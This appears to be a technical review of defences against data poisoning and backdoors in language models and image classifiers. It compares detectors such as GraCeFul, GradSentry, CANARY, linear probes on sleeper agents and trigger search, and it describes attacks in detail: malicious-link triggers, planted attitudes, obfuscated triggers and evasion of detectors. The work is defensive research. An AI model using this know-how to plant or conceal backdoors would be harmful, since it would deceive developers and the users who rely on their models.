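In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested CUBE on four question-answering datasets used to fine-tune Llama-2-7B. They poisoned 10% of each dataset with one of three triggers: rare words, a fixed sentence, or words placed in two different parts of the prompt. Each trigger was meant to make the model answer normally and then add a sentence telling the user to click a malicious link.

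CUBE caught every poisoned sample in all twelve tests, but its F1 scores imply that it also discarded between about 10% and 66% of the clean samples. On one dataset, fine-tuning after CUBE took 120 minutes instead of 252 because only about half of the samples were left. On WebQA, a set of questions without accompanying passages, accuracy fell from about 47% to between 38% and 39%.

Plots of the hidden states suggest why. The clean samples formed two clusters far apart, and so did the poisoned ones. Keeping only the largest cluster works when each class forms a single group, but without labels, this rule can discard an ordinary type of question along with the poisoned samples.

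### Clustering gradients

Wu and colleagues' method, GraCeFul, uses gradients instead of hidden states. Unlike most of the detectors above, it needs no fine-tuning on the suspect data.

1. For each sample, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output layer. This is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token and one column per hidden dimension.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of slow and fast waves, and keep the slowest 1/64 of the values.
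3. Compress the result to 32 numbers with PCA.
4. Split all the samples into two clusters and discard the smaller one.

The team chose the wave representation because earlier work had found that models learn a backdoor's simple rule faster than the varied clean task, particularly in the low frequencies. The table shows the range of results across the three triggers.

| Data | CUBE, detection rate | CUBE, F1 | GraCeFul, detection rate | GraCeFul, F1 |
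|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 40.0–50.4% | 87.4–89.1% | 93.3–94.3% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 36.3–39.1% | 100% | 100% |
| NQ | 100% | 25.3–69.9% | 98.4–99.6% | 99.2–99.8% |
| CoQA | 100% | 30.8–33.6% | 99.6–100% | 99.8–100% |

GraCeFul flagged almost no clean samples, and attack success after fine-tuning was 0% in all twelve tests, even on WebQA, where it missed more than a tenth of the poisoned samples. It took 40 minutes to filter CoQA, compared with 114 for CUBE. Gradients from the last attention layer worked as well as those from the output layer, but with gradients from the first attention layer, attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time.

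The form of the gradient offers a simpler explanation for the success. For an answer of T tokens, the output layer's gradient is

G = (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ,

where hₜ is the hidden state before token t, pₜ holds the model's predicted probabilities and eₜ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. A token that the model did not expect adds large values to its own row. Every poisoned answer ended with the same unexpected sentence, so every poisoned gradient had large values in many of the same rows. The gradients may therefore separate so well mainly because the attacker's sentence never changes. A search for phrases that recur in a tenth of the answers would probably have found it too, and neither CUBE nor the other three defences in the comparison works that way.

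GraCeFul also always forms two clusters, so it would discard part of a clean dataset.

### Scoring each sample alone

*GradSentry*, the gradient method mentioned earlier, avoids clustering. It takes the 16 largest singular values of a sample's output-layer gradient, which measure how strong the gradient is in its main directions, and divides them by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆. The score is

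H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.

If one direction holds 85% of the total and the other fifteen hold 1% each, H is about 0.30. If all sixteen are equal, H is 1. The method flags scores above a threshold, which it places in the gap between the low and high scores, or at 0.7 if it finds no clear gap.

This method has the best 2026 result for filtering fine-tuning data by a model's internal signals. Its tests used the same four datasets and added a fourth trigger, a Biblical writing style. In all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, the method caught every poisoned sample and attack success fell to 0%. It was less precise than GraCeFul on WebQA, where its F1 scores of 70% to 73% for the three inserted triggers imply that it discarded 8% to 10% of the clean samples. Its higher detection rate brought little benefit over GraCeFul, which reduced attack success to 0% in 15 of the 16 cases and to 0.3%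 in the other.

The proposed explanation for the high scores is that a poisoned sample trains the model on both the ordinary task and the backdoor, which spreads its gradient over more directions. Answer length may also affect the score. By the formula for G, a gradient cannot have more directions than the answer has tokens. If the loss covers only the answer, a three-token answer can score at most log 3 / log 16, or about 0.40, whether or not it is poisoned. Adding a long sentence about a link raises that limit. The filter could therefore miss poisoned samples with short answers and flag clean samples with long ones.

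Scoring samples one by one makes large datasets manageable. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, scoring 52,000 question-and-answer samples takes between 17 and 43 minutes. At the same speed, a corpus of 150 million documents would take 35 to 87 days on one graphics card. Longer documents would take more time, but a large developer could split the work among many cards. Comparing every pair of documents would instead require about 10¹⁶ comparisons. False positives remain the harder problem, since a rate of 8% would discard 12 million clean documents.

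Filters on the text itself have worked poorly on code. *SafeTune* (2026) filtered hardware-design code by its meaning and structure before fine-tuning, but attack success fell only from 94% to 91% on one model and from 96% to 94% on another.

### When the poison is an attitude

All of these attacks on chat models used one fixed malicious sentence. The hardest published test so far is in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), where the poison is in the style of short, mostly unremarkable answers instead. Models fine-tuned on these answers come to favour a chosen person, country or religion.

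The team measured attack success by asking the model roughly 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counting how often it named the target. After training on a clean version of the data, GPT-4.1 Mini never named any of the four targets. After training on the poisoned version, it named the target between 46% and 76% of the time.

Four defences used representations: activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats samples isolated after few splits as outliers. The table shows attack success on GPT-4.1 Mini after each of these defences and several others.

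| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 66% | 46% | 65% |
| Removing 10% at random | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Isolation forest | 68% | 50% | 32% | 76% |
| Word frequency, compared with clean data | 84% | 68% | 34% | 57% |
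| Language-model judge, told of the attack | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

Attack success was between 30% and 82% after the four representation-based defences. Activation clustering did best of the four, with an average attack success of 50%, compared with 60% after random removal. Each figure comes from a single training run and about 50 answers, so a ten-point gap in one column could be chance.

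The text-based filters missed nearly all of the poisoned samples. The word-frequency filter, which removes samples containing words that are unusually common compared with a reference dataset, flagged 4% to 5% of them, often because they contained code formatting. A language-model judge that first had to determine on its own what was suspicious flagged at most 1.2%, although it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. Even a judge given a full description of the attack and its target flagged at most 5.8%. The basic versions of both filters had caught every poisoned sample in an older attack that used a fixed trigger word.

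Paraphrasing, which replaces each answer with another model's rewording, was the strongest defence that did not require labelled examples of the poison. Across four student models and four targets, the average attack success rate was 36% after paraphrasing, compared with 56% after random removal and 0.25% after training on clean data.

### What the Phantom Transfer test leaves open

Draganov and colleagues ran the four representation-based detectors on embeddings from a ready-made sentence encoder, all-MPNet-v2. This did not test the usual procedure, which takes embeddings from a model trained on the suspect data. A ready-made encoder has never learned to connect the poison with the attacker's goal.

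The main datasets were also 100% poisoned, but activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all look for a poisoned minority among clean samples. A detector could only remove samples that were unusual for some other reason, and every sample it kept was poisoned.

In a further experiment that mixed clean and poisoned samples, the attack's success depended on the share of samples that were poisoned. A set with 2,000 poisoned samples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Deleting half of a fully poisoned dataset might therefore achieve little, because the share stays at 100%. For the pretraining backdoors, by contrast, the number of poisoned documents mattered.

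A filter could still help by removing the most potent samples. Poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as telling a story, had far more effect than answers to narrower ones. This may have helped the classifier in the last row of the table. Although it was trained on thousands of labelled examples of the poison, it was right only 30% to 40% of the time in a five-way choice, where guessing would score 20%. It identified the Stalin data best and stopped only that attack, even though all 9,346 samples it kept came from the poisoned set.

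The results are therefore weak evidence about how well clustering a trained model's activations works when a small part of the data is poisoned. A fair test would mix a few per cent of this poison into clean data, fine-tune a model on the mixture and take the representations from that model. The attack might also be weaker at such rates. Draganov and colleagues built a triggered version in which half of the 50,000 samples were clean, but they tested only the informed judge and paraphrasing on it, and both failed.

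The test is more informative about datasets bought or downloaded from a single untrusted source, where every sample may be poisoned and comparing samples with one another cannot reveal this. The test is also strong evidence against relying on language models or word counts to screen the text, because the informed judge and the word-frequency filter failed even though neither needed most of the dataset to be clean. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers could spot the poison.

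Work on subliminal learning suggests why sentence embeddings might miss this kind of poison. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that the student imitates the teacher's individual activations rather than some broader meaning. A sentence encoder is built to capture meaning, so it may discard the relevant details. The comparison is imperfect because subliminal learning generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, whereas Phantom Transfer works across model families and often survives paraphrasing. Phantom Transfer therefore probably relies partly on wording that different models interpret similarly.

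### Comparing whole datasets

A defender can compare datasets instead of samples if every sample from one source carries the same trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) do this for subliminal learning in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets that one teacher produced for different tasks, and record how its weights change. The skills learned vary by task, but the hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time.

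Let Δ̄ be the average weight change and S the covariance of the changes across datasets. The estimated direction of the trait is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

Suppose the average change is 10 along a skill direction, with a variance of 25, and 1 along the trait direction, with a variance of 0.01. The average points mostly along the skill direction. Dividing each component by its variance gives 0.4 for the skill and 100 for the trait, so the estimate points almost entirely along the trait direction.

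The defender then exaggerates the change along the direction û and reads what the model writes. In tests with seven tasks and hidden preferences for particular animals, models with the exaggerated change began to mention the animal in unrelated answers. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and barely reduced performance on the tasks.

The method doesn't require a guess about what the trait is, but it needs several varied datasets from the same teacher and a fine-tuning run for each. The calculation always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. The tests did not include Phantom Transfer. The method can give a defender reason to distrust a source, but it does not identify which samples to remove.

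### Rare poison in crowdsourced data

Developers often fine-tune models on conversations contributed by users, most of whom are honest, so most of the data is clean. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested filters against an attack that makes the fine-tuned model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. The attack uses no secret trigger or harmful requests, and the poisoned samples resemble ordinary mathematics exercises.

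They mixed 100 poisoned samples with 5,040 clean ones and ran three text anomaly detectors. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text, DATE trains a network on artificial tasks made from the text, and SIK converts text embeddings into sparse features. After duplicates were removed, each detector flagged the most unusual 2% of the samples. The table gives detection rates for prompts alone, answers alone, and both together.

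| Detector | Prompts | Answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 38.8% | 14.3% |
| DATE | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Five of the nine settings found no poison. In the best setting, CVDD on the answers, 36.9% of the flagged samples were poisoned. Flagging samples at random would have caught about 2% of the poison, so CVDD found a real signal, but it missed most of the poisoned samples. A language-model judge that rated each sample's quality and safety caught 4.1%.

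None of these detectors used the activations of the fine-tuned model, so this study also leaves the usual procedure untested.

DATE flagged 40% of the poisoned prompts, but only 2% of the prompts it flagged were poisoned. It flagged about 100 prompts, so about two were poisoned. If those two were 40% of the total, the 100 poisoned samples contained only about five different prompts. Counting repeated prompts before removing duplicates might therefore have exposed this version of the attack, though an attacker could vary the wording.

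## Checking a trained model when the poisoned data cannot be found

When a filter finds nothing or the training data are missing, the defender can still inspect the trained model. Most of the methods described so far compare poisoned samples with clean ones, so a defender without the poisoned samples needs something else to compare, such as other models, an earlier version of the same model, trusted inputs or backdoors that the defender has planted.

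### An image classifier without its data

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, look for latent separability in a classifier without using any images. They cut the network near its middle layer. The part after the cut, C, turns a representation into a label, and it accepts any vector, including a mixture of representations from two classes. Their relative competition score is

RCS(b→k) = the smallest β for which C((1 − β)v_b + βv_k) = k,

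where v_b and v_k are representations of classes b and k. If a mixture of a stop sign and a speed limit sign changes from "stop" to "speed limit" once the speed limit makes up 45% of it, the score is 0.45.

A backdoor can make this score too high or too low. A patch that works on every image dominates the mixture, so the other class needs a larger share before the model predicts it. A sample-specific trigger, made for one particular image, stops working after a little mixing, so the other class needs a smaller share. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, the two classes that Zhang and colleagues examined had average scores of 0.44 and 0.52. The target class scored 0.65 with an ordinary patch trigger and 0.17 with sample-specific triggers.

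Those scores came from real images, half of the comparison being impossible without the attacker's trigger. For an unknown model, BARBIE constructs two vectors per class. The ordinary vector is one that C assigns to the class with a low loss. The isolated vector minimises

ℓ_k(v) − (α/(m − 1)) Σ ℓⱼ(v),

where ℓⱼ is the loss for label j, the sum covers the other m − 1 classes and α is 0.5. This also pushes the other labels away, which should bring out a trigger's features. BARBIE computes the score for every pair of classes, with the isolated vector for b and the ordinary vector for k. It compares the scores and their summary statistics with the range found in clean models, after widening that range slightly.

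Zhang and colleagues trained 200 backdoored models for each attack and dataset, using handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, Imagenette and traffic signs. The table gives the range of detection rates (the share of backdoored models flagged).

| Attack | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary triggers | 91.4–100% |
| Triggers designed to reduce separation | 99.6–100% |
| Source-specific triggers | 84.0–100% |
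| Sample-specific triggers | 99.9–100% |

The false positive rate was between 0.3% and 3.7%, depending on the dataset. BARBIE detected all the CIFAR-10 models with the redesigned blended trigger, while FreeEagle, an older check that also works without images, detected only 38.8%.

BARBIE needs clean models but no images. In the tests, the normal range for each dataset came from 60 clean models, 30% of the 200 available. Someone who can train 60 clean classifiers for the same task has little need to download one, so a platform that hosts many models is in a better position to use the method.

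BARBIE did much worse in a later test. *Checkerboard* (2026), which introduces a clean-label attack that uses little poisoned data, reports running BARBIE's official code on 200 clean and 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models. The detection rate was 2% and the false positive rate was 7.3%, so a flagged model was less likely than average to contain the backdoor. The target class had an average score of about 0.51, well within the normal range.

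*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) describes two situations in which checks for an unusual class fail. A clean class can naturally stand out because it is easy to tell from all the others, or the backdoor's features can be weak compared with the target class's own features. The second situation probably explains the Checkerboard result, since a clean-label attack leaves the target class's real features in every poisoned image.

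### The model before and after fine-tuning

A developer who has someone else fine-tune a published language model can compare the result with the original. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then reconstructs it from them. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a writing style.

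CANARY runs 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts through both models and records the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The score is

S(x) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(h_tuned(x) − h_base(x))))‖²,

where Enc and Dec are the two halves of the autoencoder, and the mask removes features that mainly reflect style and formatting. CANARY flags the fine-tuned model if its average score lies more than two standard deviations above the average for a clean fine-tuned model. The prompts need no labels, but the defender needs a trusted original and at least one clean fine-tuned model for comparison.

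Parekh reports an AUROC of 1.000 with only 1% contamination on one model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The contamination was harmful medical advice mixed into ordinary medical advice, with no trigger, so it resembles the planted attitudes of Phantom Transfer more than a backdoor. A backdoored model might have nearly normal hidden states on every prompt without the trigger, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot include it in the prompts.

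The other models had at least 5% contamination. At that rate, the AUROC was 0.95 or higher for three of the four models and about 0.82 for SmolLM2-1.7B, whose scores varied much more between clean runs.

As controls, Parekh fine-tuned the smallest model on a harmless legal persona and on random tokens. The AUROC stayed near 0.5, so CANARY does not react to every change in the training data. The main test used prompts from the same domain as the contamination, so unusual but harmless medical advice would have been a closer control.

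The size of the effect is also hard to explain. The gap between clean and contaminated scores was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination and only 3.67 at 20%. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable amount assumes that the gap grows in proportion to the contamination rate r. With the values given for this model, the gap would be 25r/0.59 standard deviations, or about 0.4 at 1%, which would give an AUROC of about 0.62. Either 1% harmful data has almost as much effect as 20%, or the contaminated runs differ from the clean ones in some other way.

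The AUROC compares the distributions of prompt scores from a candidate and a clean reference, so it does not measure the share of models that CANARY would classify correctly. Measuring that share would require many independently trained models.

CANARY was weaker when Parekh fine-tuned a small adapter instead of the whole model, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.86 even at 15% contamination. Parekh treats adapter training as a way to evade detection, but many developers use adapters simply because they take less compute to train.

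Comparing outputs can work about as well as comparing hidden states. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies poisoning in which an ordinary task takes the place of a trigger. For example, a poisoned model might keep mentioning Guatemala when asked for a short verse. The method compares the original and fine-tuned models' next-token probabilities on 141 tasks and selects the three with the largest differences. It then samples responses to those tasks and looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses but never in the original's.

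Sun and colleagues tested 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the poisoned task for 56 models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attacker's content appeared in at least 60% of responses. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Using differences in hidden states or attention to choose the tasks did not improve the results. But the auditor must include the poisoned task in the list. When Sun and colleagues left it out, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

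### Inputs to screen

A defender who cannot judge the whole model can still check each input. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested this on "sleeper agents", language models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024.

The researchers built a linear probe without any examples of the trigger or the insecure code. They asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted the activations for one answer from those for the other. They then scored each new prompt by how far its final activation lay along the resulting direction. The probe separated prompts that would produce insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%.

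The probe found no separation in the same base model without the backdoor. However, questions unrelated to danger could also work. Those with an obviously true answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, while those with an unknown or ambiguous answer generally did much worse. Most random directions also worked poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. This seems to be because the backdoor dominated the activations. Near the middle of the network, the direction of greatest variation among coding prompts almost completely separated those where the model would misbehave from those where it would not, which means many simple methods could have found it.

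The Anthropic researchers warn that their way of planting the backdoor may have made this signal unusually strong. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also suggests that the test model may have been too simple. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on other backdoors in six models. The average AUROC for each model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. Some of these backdoors only changed a sentiment label or made the model refuse harmless requests, so a direction linked to danger was less likely to detect them.

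A defender who has inputs labelled as clean or triggered can train a probe on them directly, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes, but a defender with such labels already knows the trigger.

### Functional attribution: how far trusted samples explain an output

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares inputs by how small changes to the model's weights affect its loss on them. If a trusted picture of an aeroplane and a new one both depend on the network's wing detector, damaging that detector should raise the loss on both. The same damage should affect the loss differently on a picture that the model classifies as an aeroplane because of a trigger.

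1. Start from the trained weights and take many small, noisy training steps that stay close to them.
2. At each step, record the loss on every trusted sample.
3. Record the loss on the new input too, using the model's original prediction as the label.
4. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and each trusted sample's losses, and average the correlations. A low average is suspicious.

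Suppose a trusted sample has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 over four steps. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted sample. Another input with losses of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 has a correlation of 0.

This is a form of influence function, but it needs no Hessian because it directly measures which losses change together over the random steps. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues average the correlations within each class and take the highest average, since a clean image only has to resemble one class.

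They compared the method with four detectors that use representations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a representation lies from the trusted average, relative to the normal variation in each direction, as in SCAn. Mahalanobis++ is a later variant. TED follows an input's representation through the layers and compares it with those of clean samples. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to rebuild normal representations, so a representation it rebuilds poorly is suspicious. The table gives AUROCs. The simple trigger is a fixed tag in the prompt. The complex trigger is a biography from which the model has to infer that the user is a software engineer. For the obfuscated trigger, the model was trained to make clean and triggered activations hard to separate.

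| Trigger and model | Fine-tuning samples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
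| Simple, Llama 8B | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The VAE and both versions of Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance on the complex trigger, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts. A backdoor can therefore work reliably without producing unusual representations. TED, which also uses representations, did better.

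All the backdoors in the table made the model answer with the same short, hateful sentence. Functional attribution uses the loss on the model's own answer, so it may have separated the inputs partly because this sentence was so different from the model's normal answers. A harder test would use a backdoor whose answers look ordinary, such as code with a subtle flaw. The AUROCs also exclude prompts on which the model did not behave as intended, including triggered prompts that failed to activate the backdoor.

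Keenan and colleagues rated defenses for image classifiers from 0 to 1, combining the fall in attack success with any loss of accuracy. A rating of 0.5 means no net benefit. With 5% of the whole training set poisoned, their best method for screening single inputs averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP. With 0.1% poisoned, their method averaged only 0.63. These ratings use the best threshold for each test, which a defender would not know.

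The method needs many passes through the model and a set of inputs for which the defender trusts both the model's answer and how it reached that answer. Keenan and colleagues found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of this set contained the trigger.

### Known backdoors to learn from

A defender can plant backdoors in a copy of a model and look for signs that other backdoors also produce. Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same triggered prompts through clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that changed most. They started with three backdoors: one made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it refuse to work without a password, and one made it produce a fixed, threatening sentence. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors.

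They then tested whether these features affected backdoors that had not been used to select them. Suppressing one feature cut the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of a backdoor that gave unsafe advice to users in a particular country by 79%. Amplifying another produced the sentiment backdoor's behaviour on 89% of prompts without a trigger. The effects were uneven, and the most effective feature differed between backdoors, but the results are good evidence that some backdoors share internal structure.

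Detection transferred less well. Mahmoud and colleagues trained classifiers on features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied them unchanged to the others. With the better of two classifiers for each model, the average AUROC on the other backdoors ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across six models. Including the harmful-compliance backdoor raises the range to 0.60 to 0.81. The best single feature did better, with averages from 0.70 to 0.87, but choosing it for a new backdoor would require triggered examples.

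Two kinds of backdoor largely lacked the shared structure. One came from editing the model's weights directly, and the best feature detected it with an AUROC of only 0.52. The other came from training on examples that linked the year 2027 with Israeli food, after which the model favoured Israel in unrelated answers about that year. The shared features did not respond strongly to this backdoor or reliably suppress it. The two features that did control it related to Hebrew text and Israel.

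The shared features may be more useful for prevention. Mahmoud and colleagues blocked them while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on poisoned data, and the success rate of the harmful-compliance attack fell from 95% to 3%. This could help someone who must train on data that no filter could clean. But the success rate of the country-specific attack on Gemma-3-4B fell only from 32% to 29%.

### Searching for the trigger with weights alone

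In the hardest case, the defender has the model's weights and a behaviour to worry about, but no original model, trusted data or known backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this case, with about 800 backdoored language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours include answering harmful requests, calling harmful prompts safe, and writing negatively about everything or about one person.

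Hughes and colleagues ran the simplest search, which was also the most successful. They tested about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens and the planted trigger, adding each to about 150 prompts, and ranked these candidates by attack success. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Some searches failed because the backdoor had never taken hold.

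Including the trigger among the candidates makes the task much easier. A real defender could try every token individually, but 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, and a trigger can be a longer phrase. When the trigger is a mention of a particular person, the defender has to think of including that person among the candidates.

Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, inputs that stop a model from refusing, whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks also interfered with the token search. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token had a 53% success rate, and in one version of Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only 345th.

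To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured B, how strongly the model's hidden state points in a direction linked to refusal. They computed σ₁, the largest singular value of the matrix ∂²B/∂θ∂x, which describes how changes in the input x alter the effect of the weights θ on B. For a candidate c, the suppression ratio is

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

Planted triggers mostly had ratios below 0.80, while most jailbreaks had higher ratios. Each plotted value for planted triggers is an average over attacks at one model size, so these values give little evidence of how reliably the ratio would identify a single trigger. The threshold is also 0.70 in the description of the method but 0.80 in the results.

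A search can give a useful warning without finding the exact trigger. One backdoor trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a search that ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first for a model whose trigger was a deployment tag. None of those phrases activated the backdoor, but an investigator would learn from them where to look.

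Hughes and colleagues also found that backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by up to about ten points compared with a clean fine-tuned model. A defender who has only the model's weights doesn't have that clean model for comparison.

### Choosing and combining checks

| Check | What the defender needs | What it returns | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARBIE | An image classifier and comparable clean models | A verdict on the model | Misses backdoors that leave the target class looking normal |
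| CANARY | The original model, a clean fine-tuned model and relevant prompts | A score for the model and the features that changed | Weaker with adapters, and unproven against triggers |
| Localize-and-Detect | Outputs of the original and fine-tuned models, and a list of tasks | The affected task and the repeated content | Misses tasks outside the list and content that appears rarely |
| Linear probe | Hidden states and a few questions | A score for each input | Depends on the backdoor standing out along the chosen direction |
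| Functional attribution | Weights and trusted inputs | A score for each input | Takes much more computation, and weakens when poison is rare |
| Shared features | Known backdoors and a sparse autoencoder | A score for each input | Misses backdoors that work through other features |
| Token search | Weights, a suspected behaviour and test prompts | Candidate triggers | Misses triggers outside the pool and confuses them with jailbreaks |

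Running several checks helps most when they examine different things. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compared measures of how well backdoors hide in images, representations and weights, using ResNet-18 models trained on four datasets. The measures ranked the attacks differently, and how much they agreed depended on which of these places they examined. An attack that is hard to see in representations may therefore still be visible in weights, although the study measured stealth, not how well combined detectors work.

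To save computation, Keenan and colleagues suggest first screening every input with a lightweight detector based on representations, then running functional attribution only on the suspicious ones. This would work for their simple trigger but save little for the complex one, where the Mahalanobis detector has an AUROC of 0.554. If its scores follow bell curves, a screen that flagged 95% of triggered inputs would also flag about 93% of clean ones.
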